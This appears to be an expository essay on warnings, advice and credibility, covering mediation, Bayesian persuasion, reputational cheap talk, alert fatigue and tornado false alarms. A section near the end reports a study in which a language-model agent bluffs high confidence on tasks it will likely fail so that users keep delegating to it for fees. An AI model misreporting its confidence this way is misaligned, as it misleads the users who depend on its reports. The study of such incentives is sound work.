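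This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea from Robert Aumann's 1974 work. A mediator draws a combination of moves from a known distribution, and each player does best to follow her own recommendation if the others follow theirs. The broader term "advisory equilibrium" here means any equilibrium in which recipients follow a recommendation because doing so is their best choice. It covers the two captains as well as the single port that obeys a biased warner.

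Advice can meet the obedience constraints and still do harm. Suppose the controller tells both ferries to press on in one draw out of five, and otherwise tells one to press on and the other to slow down. Each captain still does best to follow the advice if the other does, but they average only 4.8, less than they would get without a controller. Captains may also ignore advice that would benefit them both. If the controller told both to slow down in four draws out of five, and otherwise told only one to, each captain would average 6.8 if both always obeyed. But a captain who heard "slow down" would know there was an 8/9 chance that the other had heard it too, so she would expect 8 from pressing on and only 6.56 from slowing down.

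### When people follow optional advice

Duffy and Feltovich tested all of these schemes, plus one in which a coin toss decided which player was told to press on. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The instructions called the moves only X and Y and said the recommendations were optional. A quiz checked that participants understood this. The last column shows how often their moves would have matched the recommendations if they had ignored them and played the 2/5 equilibrium.

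| How the mediator draws | Payoff if both follow | Is following a best response? | Followed, all rounds | Followed, last five rounds | Matches if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes, equal chances | 6.33 | Yes | 73% | 76% | 53% |
| Coin toss | 6.00 | Yes | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| Both press on, one in five | 4.80 | Yes | 54% | 53% | 48% |
| Both slow down, four in five | 6.80 | No | 60% | 51% | 58% |

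People followed advice most when it met the obedience constraints and also offered a higher expected payoff than they would have had without it. They largely ignored the scheme with the highest joint payoff, so they weren't simply doing as the experimenters suggested. Duffy and Feltovich also report a referee's alternative explanation, which is that in the two successful schemes a player can work out the chances of the other's move using only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, while the other two schemes require thirds or ninths.

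Ignoring the advice was not generally a mistake. In the two successful schemes, participants would have earned an average of 0.4 to 0.5 points less per round by making the opposite move. In the other two, making the opposite move would have made almost no difference. Under the scheme that sometimes told both players to press on, following the advice was a best response only if the opponent also followed it, and too many opponents did not. Average earnings ranged from 5.18 to 5.65 across the four schemes, and the differences were not statistically significant.

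Doubt about the other player also explains an earlier result. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, privately recommended moves in a similar game and found participants reluctant to follow certain recommendations. Participants did play the correlated equilibrium against robots that always followed recommendations, even when other people received the robots' earnings. Cason and Sharma therefore attributed the reluctance to uncertainty about what human opponents would do rather than to feelings about those opponents' pay.

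Duffy and Feltovich report that participants in the main version still followed about 80% of recommendations. Given the payoffs, ignoring the others could be reasonable. A player advised to make the cautious move would get 21 from either move if her opponent was certain to follow. If the opponent followed each recommendation only 80% of the time, the cautious move would bring 22.2 and the aggressive one 22.8. An obedience constraint that holds with equality can therefore fail as soon as the recipient doubts that others will obey.

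Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed a recommendation policy that revealed only part of the available information and should have raised the group's welfare. In an online experiment with 2,600 participants, it did no better than revealing everything, even when individual and group interests agreed, because too few people followed it. Even fewer followed it when those interests clashed.

### A warner bound to a rule

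The traffic controller had no stake in the outcome and followed a known procedure. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies what a self-interested sender can achieve if it can also commit to a procedure. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result truthfully.

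If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge understands the procedure perfectly but still reaches the right verdict only 70 times out of 100, no more often than by acquitting everyone.

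The alarmist with *s* = 0.2 can do the same to the port with the 0.7 threshold, which ignores the alarmist's warnings when the alarmist has made no commitment. Suppose the alarmist binds itself to warn only when the storm chance *p* exceeds *t*. A warning then means an average storm chance of (1 + *t*)/2, so the port obeys if *t* is at least 0.4. The table gives average daily losses in multiples of the loss from one storm. Both columns include the same storm damage, but the cost of closure is 0.2 in the warner's column and 0.7 in the port's.

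| Warns above | Days with a warning | Storm chance after a warning | Port's response | Port's loss | Loss as the warner counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | Ignores | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.70 | Obeys | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | Obeys | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.85 | Obeys | 0.455 | 0.305 |

A warner that writes its own rule will choose 0.4, or perhaps slightly more to be sure the port complies. At 0.4, the port closes on 60% of days and is no better off than it would be with no warner. It does what it would have done anyway on days without a warning, and on warning days the chance of a storm equals the port's threshold, so closing and staying open are equally good for it. The port benefits only if someone makes the warner accept a stricter rule. So even if a well-informed principal follows every warning, that is not evidence that the warnings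 benefit it.

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) treats persuasion and mediation as versions of the same problem. A designer chooses what the players learn but cannot force them to act, and so can only bring about actions that they will choose to take.

### Who could hold the warner to its rule?

Bergemann and Morris explain in *Information Design* that, taken literally, these models describe a real designer who can commit. Without that commitment, the alarmist would go back to warning at any storm chance above 0.2. A single calm day after a warning would not expose the breach, since 30% of warnings are followed by calm even when the warner keeps its word. An auditor with a long record could notice that the warner was warning on 80% of days instead of 60%, and that only 60% of warnings came true instead of 70%. For the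 commitment to hold, the warner would also have to lose something when caught, such as its licence or the port's future trust.

Automation is another possible source of commitment. A siren wired to a gauge can't sound early to suit its owner, as long as the port can inspect the wiring and the owner can't secretly reset the gauge. The prosecutor is committed in a similar way, because he chooses the tests but can't change their results.

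Evidence can sometimes replace the promise. Suppose the alarmist can prove that the chance of a storm exceeds 0.4 without revealing the exact figure, and the port closes only when it sees this proof. The alarmist can't produce the proof when the chance is 0.3, and when the chance is 0.8 it could prove more but doesn't need to. The result is the same as under the binding rule, and the port again gains nothing.

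### An alert worth waiting for

A warner needs no outside enforcement if it never wants to break its rule. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, design an alert of this kind for situations such as bank runs, where fear of a disaster can cause it. In their simplest example, retold here as a bank run, two depositors have money in a bank that may be sound, fragile or doomed. Whatever the depositors do, a sound bank survives and a doomed one fails. A fragile bank fails if either depositor withdraws.

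A depositor who withdraws today gets 1. If she never withdraws, she gets 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. If she waits and withdraws tomorrow, she gets 1, minus a delay cost *c* if the bank fails. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of being sound, 80% of being fragile and 10% of being doomed. A depositor who expects the other depositor to withdraw today would average only 0.2 by leaving her money in. So both may withdraw and bring down a fragile bank that would otherwise have survived, which Basak and Zhou call panic. Announcing at the start that the bank isn't doomed would not rule out panic, because leaving the money in would still bring only 0.22 on average if the other depositor withdrew.

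Instead, a regulator promises to issue an alert tomorrow if and only if the bank's failure is inevitable by then, either because the bank was doomed from the start or because it was fragile and someone has withdrawn. A depositor who waits and sees the alert should withdraw, since she would otherwise get nothing. If she plans to withdraw tomorrow with or without an alert, she should withdraw today to avoid a possible delay cost. Her two sensible plans are therefore to withdraw now or to wait and follow the alert.

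Suppose she fears the worst, that the other depositor will withdraw today. If she waits, there will be no alert only if the bank is sound, so waiting gives her

2 × 0.1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.9,

which is more than 1 whenever *c* is below 1/9. More generally, if *g* is the chance that the bank is sound, *c* has to be below *g*/(1 − *g*). With a delay cost of 0.05 she gets 1.055 by waiting even if the other panics. Both depositors therefore wait, and a fragile bank survives. This conclusion doesn't require either to trust the other to stay calm, which is what undermined the advice in the Chicken experiments.

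The regulator has no reason to cheat if it only wants to prevent failures, because the alert comes only when failure can no longer be prevented. If it also wanted to slow withdrawals from a doomed bank, it would be tempted to hold the alert back, and depositors would have less reason to wait for it.

The alert has to come soon enough. At a delay cost of 0.2, a depositor who waits while another withdraws at once would get only 0.92, and panic would again be possible. Depositors must also be unsure whether the bank is doomed. If the regulator announced beforehand that it was not, this would remove the risk that makes waiting pointless for someone who intends to withdraw anyway, and the argument would fail. Basak and Zhou add that the method works for discouraging an irreversible step, such as a withdrawal, but not for encouraging one, such as an investment. It also requires people to be free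 to choose when they act.

Basak and Zhou compare their alert with bank stress tests. American regulators announced one in February 2009 and published the results that May, and Basak and Zhou cite several studies that judged it effective. That fits the theory, but a single episode during a financial crisis can't show that the model correctly explains why people waited.

### Help that backfires

Some well-meaning warners do need commitment, because without it they cannot keep from helping. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs two games in which an AI system knows something that a defender and an attacker do not. The AI shares the defender's goals and makes no errors, yet the defender does worse than it would without the AI.

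In one game, the defender either guesses which of two equally likely states is the true one or declines to guess, while the attacker chooses between a harsh attack and a mild one. The defender loses 10 if she guesses wrong. A correct guess gives her 2 against the harsh attack and 4 against the mild one, while declining gives her 1 and 3 respectively. The attacker gains from the harsh attack only if the defender guesses correctly, and from the mild one only if she declines. Without the AI, the defender declines, the attacker chooses the mild attack, and the defender gets 3.

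If the AI can tell her the state privately, it always does, because the information raises her payoff by 1 whichever attack is coming. The attacker expects her to guess correctly and switches to the harsh attack, so she gets 2. She would get 3 again if the AI could commit to staying silent and the attacker believed the commitment.

In the other game, the AI speaks publicly and can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which she is, it launches a minor attack, and her payoff is 2. When she is strong, the AI proves it, which deters any attack and raises her payoff to 3. The AI's silence therefore reveals that she is weak and invites a major attack, which lowers her payoff to −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could protect a weak defender by also staying silent about a strong one, but once it sees that the defender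 is strong, silence would only lower her payoff.

Both games use payoffs chosen to show that help can backfire, so they don't indicate how often it does in practice. Both results also depend on the attacker knowing about the AI. In the first game, an attacker who didn't know would stick with the mild attack, and the defender would get 4.

An AI also needs no commitment to stay silent when speaking would not help. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states and public announcements. In two of the states the defender has a winning move if she knows the state, and in the other two the attacker does. Announcing the state every time leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, the same as with no advice. Announcing only the two states that favour her raises it to 3/4. The AI has no reason to announce the other two, since that would only show the attacker how to win.

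## Reputation: what a warner's record does to its next warning

A warner that cannot commit itself to a rule may still follow one because it wants to be believed next time. Its reputation is what the principal currently believes about its accuracy or its motives. The principal revises that belief each time it compares a message with what then happened, which changes how much weight the next warning deserves.

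### How much one false alarm reveals

Suppose a harbour master thinks her warner is equally likely to be careful, with false alarms in 5% of safe periods, or careless, with false alarms in 50%. A warning comes and no storm was on its way. Bayes' rule gives

P(careful | false alarm) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 9%.

If the two rates were 20% and 40%, the same false alarm would lower her belief only to 33%. The damage to the warner's reputation depends on how much more often a careless warner makes that kind of error than a careful one. If a storm that every competent forecaster would have expected to hit turns away in its last hour, the false alarm should do almost no damage.

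Suppose storms come in 2% of periods, both types of warner catch 90% of them, and the port's action threshold is 5%.

| False-alarm rates, careful and careless | Storm chance after a first warning | Storm chance after a warning that follows one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 20% and 40% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

The port should obey the first warning in both cases. After one false alarm, it should ignore the next warning if the rates are 5% and 50%, but still obey it if they are 20% and 40%.

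A true warning does not repair the damage here, because careful and careless warners catch storms equally often. The warner recovers by staying silent when no storm is coming. If careful warners have a false-alarm rate of 5% and careless ones 50%, four quiet, safe periods bring the harbour master's belief that the warner is careful back above one half.

### Credibility built and then spent

People may doubt a warner's motives as well as its accuracy. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a principal who can learn about another party's motives only from its conduct. According to Morris's summary of this line of work in *Political Correctness* (2001), a friendly adviser always tells the truth, while a hostile one sometimes tells the truth to gain trust and sometimes lies to exploit it.

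If the harbour master is 80% sure that her warner is friendly, and a hostile warner would tell the truth half the time, a report that proves true raises her belief to 89%. If the warner sees the danger perfectly, a single false report lowers her belief to zero, because a friendly warner would never have made one. Morris notes that Bénabou and Laroque gave advisers imperfect information. A false report can then be an honest mistake, so one lie does not necessarily reveal that an adviser is hostile.

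A hostile warner will lie when the gain from being believed once exceeds the value of being trusted later. A contractor that has honestly reported small faults for years could use the trust it has earned to hide a large one. A good record on minor matters is therefore weaker evidence when the stakes are unusually high or the relationship is about to end. When the stakes are ordinary, the value of future trust gives even a hostile warner a reason to be honest, and Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

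*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) tested whether advisers restrain themselves in this way. Groups of five investors and one adviser played 20 rounds. Project quality ranged from 0 to 5, and investors could gain only if it was 3 or higher and enough of them invested. The adviser had a noisy reading of the quality and gained from full investment whenever the quality was above 0. In one equilibrium of the single-round game, the adviser recommends investing whenever the reading is above 0, and the investors comply.

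Over repeated rounds, advisers typically did not recommend investing when it was certain to harm the investors, and they often held back when it might have helped them but success was difficult. Investors were more likely to follow advisers who recommended investment less often. Automated advisers that used the single-round strategy earned no more, and their investors earned significantly less. A record of bad advice also counted against advisers in new groups that knew their history. Of the changes Cooper and his co-authors tried, giving advisers more accurate information helped them most to keep their credibility.

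A principal might try to keep an adviser honest by threatening never to listen again after a lie. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) argue that this threat is hard to believe, because ignoring useful advice for ever hurts both sides and they would rather make up. If the two can renegotiate, the principal cannot get close to her best possible outcome and has to compromise, for example by sometimes doing what the adviser wants even though she knows better. To get honest reports from an alarmist, a port may have to close a little more often than it would like.

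### Honest warners who fear looking biased

Morris modeled what happens when the honest adviser also thinks about its reputation. The state of the world is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an adviser gets a reading of it that is usually right. The adviser either shares the decision-maker's goals or always wants a higher action. After the decision, both see the true state, then play once more with a new state.

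Suppose state 1 is a storm, the warner's readings are right 80% of the time, and the harbour master thinks the warner is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist. She sets precautions equal to the chance of a storm. In the last period, an honest warner reports its reading and an alarmist always warns, so a warning means a 60% chance of a storm and silence means a 20% chance. If both types also behaved this way in the first period, her belief that the warner is honest would change as follows.

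| What happened | Belief that the warner is honest |
|---|---|
| No warning | 100% |
| Warning, then a storm | 44% |
| Warning, then calm | 17% |

Even a correct warning lowers the harbour master's estimate of the chance that the warner is honest, from 50% to 44%, because an alarmist warns before every storm and an honest warner before only 80% of them. An honest warner with an alarming reading therefore has a reason to stay silent, even though it wants the same outcome as the harbour master and cares about its reputation only because it hopes to be useful next time.

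In this example, the honest warner has little incentive to suppress an alarming reading. If losses equal the squared gap between precautions and the state, suppressing the reading raises the expected loss today by 0.32 and lowers it in the next period by 0.026. As long as the alarmist always warns, the honest warner would lie only if the next decision mattered more than 12 times as much as this one. That could be true of an adviser who expects a much larger danger later.

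Once honest warners hold back, a warning becomes stronger evidence of bias, which gives them more reason to hold back. Morris proved that if the honest adviser cares enough about its reputation, no information passes in the first period. But in his model, reputation also leads the biased adviser to moderate its advice and lets the decision-maker learn whether her adviser is biased. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of information, depending on the model's parameters.

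The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the principal suspects. If she suspects that the warner is alarmist, an honest warner will warn too rarely. If she suspects that the warner works for a terminal operator that loses money from closures, reassurance is the suspicious message, and an honest warner has a reason to warn too often. However, honest advisers do not always avoid the suspicious message. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

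### Warners who want to look well informed

A warner that is unbiased, and not suspected of bias, can still distort its reports to seem accurate. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled an expert who wants only to look well informed to an evaluator who compares the report with what happened. In the simplest version, with two states and two possible readings, the expert can report honestly in equilibrium only if the base rate lies between 1 − *A* and *A*, where *A* is the accuracy the evaluator expects on average.

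Rare dangers often fail this test. Suppose storms come on 2% of days and the warner's readings are right 90% of the time. After an alarming reading, the chance of a storm is only about 16%. Calm is still more likely, so the warner will probably look more accurate if it stays silent. Yet a port that closes when the chance of a storm reaches 10% should close. The readings would have to be at least 98% accurate for a warner concerned about its record to give honest warnings.

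Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when an expert's readings fall on a continuous scale, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expected, because evaluators tend to treat an extreme forecast as the product of poor information. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (2002), analyses a case in which the expert can credibly send at most two messages, and so can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

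Experts who know how able they are may err in the other direction. Able experts hold more extreme beliefs, so if the evaluator expects each expert to report a considered forecast, experts want to exaggerate to seem able. Competition may not help, because in the model adding rivals leaves each expert's incentives unchanged if the experts' readings are independent given the state.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory with 94 participants over 64 rounds per session. A reporter saw a ball's shell, which was blue or orange, but not its core, and then announced a colour. If the ball came from an informative urn, the core matched the shell. If it came from an uninformative urn, the shell's colour gave no information about the core's. Reporters could announce blue after seeing an orange shell, but not orange after seeing a blue one. An evaluator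 saw the announcement and the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter was paid.

Cores were blue 60% of the time in one condition and 80% in the other. After an orange shell, the chance of a blue core was still 33% in the 60% condition and 57% in the 80% condition, so honest reporting can be an equilibrium only in the 60% condition. Experienced reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% condition and 37% in the 80% condition. This difference is in the predicted direction, but reporters misreported about half the time even where honesty earned slightly more. In most experiments on cheap talk with biased senders, by contrast, people reveal more than theory predicts.

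Evaluators judged reporters more harshly for wrongly announcing orange, the rarer colour, than for wrongly announcing blue. On average, they put the chance that the reporter had an informative urn at 15% to 17% after a mistaken orange report, against 30% to 35% after a mistaken blue one. This resembles punishing a false alarm more than a missed storm. The harsher judgment was correct in this game, because only a reporter with the uninformative urn could wrongly announce orange. But it still gave reporters a reason to suppress evidence of the less likely outcome.

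### Agencies and adversaries

A public agency that warns of recurring dangers also cares whether people act. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) was motivated by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts. In its model, an agency privately learns about each threat, and a stakeholder decides whether to take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate its information is. A warning may bring the right response today, but a false alarm would weaken responses to later warnings.

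How the agency warns depends on its current reputation. When its reputation is low, it downplays threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. When its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates threats, and does so more as its reputation declines. It discloses everything it knows only when its reputation is in a moderate range. The distortion is therefore greatest just outside that range, where a small change in reputation could sharply change the agency's conduct. Alizamir and his co-authors suggest that some real false alarms and omissions may be deliberate choices of this kind, in which case a principal who attributes every error to incompetence will be wrong about some of them.

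Terrorists, unlike storms, may change their plans in response to a warning. In *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, Bakshi and Pinker (2018) considered an attacker who may defer an attack when the public is on alert. When no attack follows, the public may take the warning for a false alarm and respond less to the next one.

Suppose that of 100 warnings, 50 concern real plots, and the attacker defers 30 of those. The public sees 20 attacks and 80 apparent false alarms. Someone who acts only when the chance of an attack is at least 30% would conclude that the warnings are not worth acting on, although half of them were justified. If people then stopped taking precautions, the attacker would have less reason to defer, and more of the warnings would be followed by attacks. To judge the warner fairly, the principal needs evidence about the plots themselves, such as arrests or captured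 plans, as well as a count of attacks.

*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) found that the attacker's delays increase warning fatigue but make an expert less tempted to exaggerate, since the expert wants to avoid too many false alarms. On balance, this can benefit both the expert and the decision-maker. Sometimes both also gain from the expert's ability to exaggerate, because it can lead to more defensive action and longer delays by the attacker.

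### Too few warnings or too many

A simple comparison shows when concern for reputation produces too few warnings. Let *F* be what a warner loses from a false alarm, in credit or in blame, and *M* what it loses from failing to warn of a disaster that then happens. If it considers nothing else, it will warn when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A principal whose threshold is 10% gets the warnings she wants only if the warner's loss from a miss, *M*, is nine times its loss from a false alarm, *F*. If the two losses are equal, the warner will stay silent until the danger is more likely than not. If *M* is 99 times *F*, it will warn her too often, at any chance above 1%.

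For unlikely catastrophes that call for only minor precautions, the warner's penalty for a miss has to be far larger relative to the penalty for a false alarm. At a warning threshold of 0.1%, it would have to be 999 times as large. Blame rarely falls that unevenly. Someone who raises the only alarm takes all the blame if it proves false, while the blame for a miss is shared among everyone who stayed silent.

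In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants in total. People hesitated to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected that, if nothing happened, others would see them as alarmist and hold them responsible for wasted resources. The pattern appeared for natural, technological and financial risks, in American and Chinese samples, and among local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. People were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence behind it.

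Some reluctance to warn is useful, because a warner who feared no blame could send warnings that aren't worth acting on. Reluctance becomes harmful when it holds back warnings about dangers that exceed the principal's threshold. Caviola and colleagues suggest offering experts anonymous ways to warn. Anonymity removes the fear of blame, but it also removes the individual track record a principal could use to learn whom to trust. An anonymous channel open only to vetted experts might keep some of the benefit of a track record, since the principal could still judge the channel as a whole.

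A high reputation can also make an adviser more cautious. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) models an expert who recommends a risky option only when the evidence is strong enough. Under a mild condition, the required strength rises with the expert's reputation. If the risky option is to stay open in doubtful weather, respected advisers will tend to recommend closure more often. A related model, *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), predicts that analysts with high reputations make fewer risky calls and that a larger share of those calls succeed, so a high success rate may partly reflect selectivity. In both models, a suitable bonus for successful recommendations can correct the excess caution.

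### Repeating advice and revising it

When a danger persists, the principal also sees whether the warner changes its mind. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, argue that people distrust advisers who repeat the same advice, because they may be biased, and advisers who revise it, because they may not know much. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health authorities recommended against masks for the general public, then reversed the advice within months. A revision like this can be a sound response to new evidence and still reduce trust.

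In the model, a hidden pot is either blue or red and stays the same colour throughout. Each period, the adviser draws balls, each with a 60% chance of matching the pot's colour, and recommends a colour to a guesser. The adviser may be unbiased, or may always want the guess to be blue or always want it to be red. The two biases are equally likely. The guesser earns money only for correct guesses.

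If the guesser has no other information, theory predicts that she will always follow the advice. Suppose half of advisers are unbiased and right 70% of the time. A biased adviser always names the same colour, which is right half the time, so advice is right 60% of the time overall and doing the opposite would be right only 40% of the time. If an adviser keeps naming the same colour, she may suspect a bias, but she still has no reason to favour the other colour. If she can draw balls of her own, it can be sensible to reject advice that contradicts her draws, whether the adviser has switched colours or repeated the same one.

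In the experiments, participants without private information followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They followed it less after a revision and after many repetitions of the same advice. Some of this distrust may have been a reasonable response to human advisers who did not play as the theory assumes. Access to private draws did not reduce the share of correct guesses, and it helped participants reject incorrect advice.

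Participants followed automated advisers more often, and repetition and revision reduced their compliance less. Kamijo and his co-authors had made the automated advisers behave as the theory prescribes. Participants may therefore have trusted them more because they had confidence in machines, or because they expected a machine to stick to its strategy.

### AI agents that overstate their confidence

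An AI agent that reports low confidence in its ability to do a task is warning its user against delegating it. If the agent earns a fee only when the user delegates, that warning costs it money. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model this conflict in *The Confidence Game*. The user can do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent, which is less of a burden but risks failure. The agent knows its true chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees how well it performs only when she delegates.

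In their two-period game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a high report, so the agent could bluff on a hard task without losing her trust. When the user delegates only after high reports, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure always bluffs. If one failure would lose the user's trust and the agent cares enough about the next fee, it bluffs only some of the time. The agent can even gain by under-reporting, because a rejected task produces no evidence of failure, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

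Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on present and future fees, the model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent always will. It predicted that the user would delegate after a high report only 68% of the time, when she always would, so a model that predicted its user's choices better might bluff more.

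The distortion also appeared on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy. It was already overconfident when asked directly, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its accuracy on answers where it claimed at least 90% confidence fell from 87% to 74%.

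Using the reporting pattern from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent reports, she would avoid less than a third of that loss. She couldn't avoid the rest, because a bluff looks the same as an honest high report. These figures come from one language model and a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule, so they don't measure losses among real users. In the simulation, when all the agents were strategic, a user who believed their reports did better than she would have without an agent only if at least 64% of the agents were of the more able type.

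## False alarms, habituation and missing feedback

A warner's record can affect how the principal responds to its next warning only if the principal knows the record and notices the warning. Researchers use "cry-wolf effect" for a loss of trust caused by false alarms, and "alert fatigue" more loosely for any decline in people's response to frequent alerts. Alert fatigue therefore covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

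### Three reasons a response fades

A principal who doesn't act on a warning may have correctly worked out that few of the warnings she gets are true. She may have habituated, meaning that she no longer notices a signal she has met many times. Or she may notice and believe the warning but lack the time or means to protect herself.

Changing one thing at a time would show why a person doesn't act on warnings. If she has judged the warnings inaccurate, she should respond more once she learns that they have improved, and a new sound or colour should make little difference. If she has habituated, a new sound or colour should restore her response even if accuracy stays the same. She may also be unable to recall that a warning came, even when every warning is true. If she lacks time, she will say she noticed and believed the warning, and earlier notice or a nearer shelter will change what she does.

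Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies downstream of a dam and has sirens to warn residents if the dam fails. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, residents describe eight false alarms in about four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground, and nobody followed. One resident said another siren would probably still give her a rush of panic, but she would wait to find out whether it was real. She has lost trust in the siren but has not habituated to it, since it still frightens her.

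Her plan to wait may be a mistake, depending on how long it takes to confirm the danger and how many others also wait. In the first false alarm, residents believed they had at most an hour to get out. If she could confirm the danger in five minutes, checking would take little of that time and might spare her a pointless evacuation. If confirmation took 40 minutes, or if everyone waited and then left by the same road at once, waiting could be fatal.

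### False alarms in experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran well-known early experiments on false alarms, described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. According to Nautilus, he threatened participants with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. This is evidence about whether people trust warnings, not whether they act on them.

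*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites 1995 work by Bliss that measured responses directly and found that people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. This suggests inference rather than habituation, which would depend on how often the alarms came, not on how often they were right.

Acting on warnings in proportion to how often they are true is still a poor policy for a single decision-maker whose costs are fixed. By closing on every warning, the port with a 10% threshold reduces its loss over 10,000 days from 200 storms' worth to 87, although only 27% of the warnings are true. If it closed on a random 27% of them, it would get only 27% of that saving and lose about 170 storms' worth. But in a town where residents' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 27% of residents should act on a warning that is true 27% of the time, so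 the response rate will follow the precision without anyone making a mistake.

People who learn a risk from experience may also underestimate it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants either read the odds or discovered them by pressing buttons that produced sample outcomes. In one choice, they could lose 3 for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The 10% risk is just above the cost-loss threshold of 3/32, or about 9.4%, so the certain loss is slightly better on average. Most people who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most who learned from experience took the gamble. Someone who samples a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Similarly, a resident who has lived through seven false alarms can be reasoning sensibly from a sample too small to show the danger.

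Missed events weaken a different kind of trust than false alarms do. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) in which participants received ten seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection each time. Frequent false alarms reduced compliance, with participants investing less than under more accurate forecasts. Frequent misses of extreme seasons reduced reliance. Participants no longer relied on a "safe" forecast, so they invested more whatever the forecast was.

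The form of a warning can matter more than the warner's false-alarm record. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn on warnings of freezing weather. They concluded that false alarms may contribute subtly to non-compliance. But adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decision quality more than reducing false alarms did. Given a probability, participants could compare the risk with their own thresholds instead of inferring it from the accuracy of past warnings.

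### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a natural place to look for a cry-wolf effect. Studies usually measure false alarms with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. This differs from the false-alarm *rate* used earlier, which is the share of harmless days that had a warning.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for other measured factors. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The association held when the ratio was calculated over different areas and periods. But casualty records don't show who heard a warning or how they responded, so the study is only indirect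 evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression did not control for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behaviour by surveying 804 people within a month of severe weather, in counties that had received tornado warnings. Where a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a respondent had taken some protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would act at the higher ratio. The same difference in the ratio was associated with about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, which they believed was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link.

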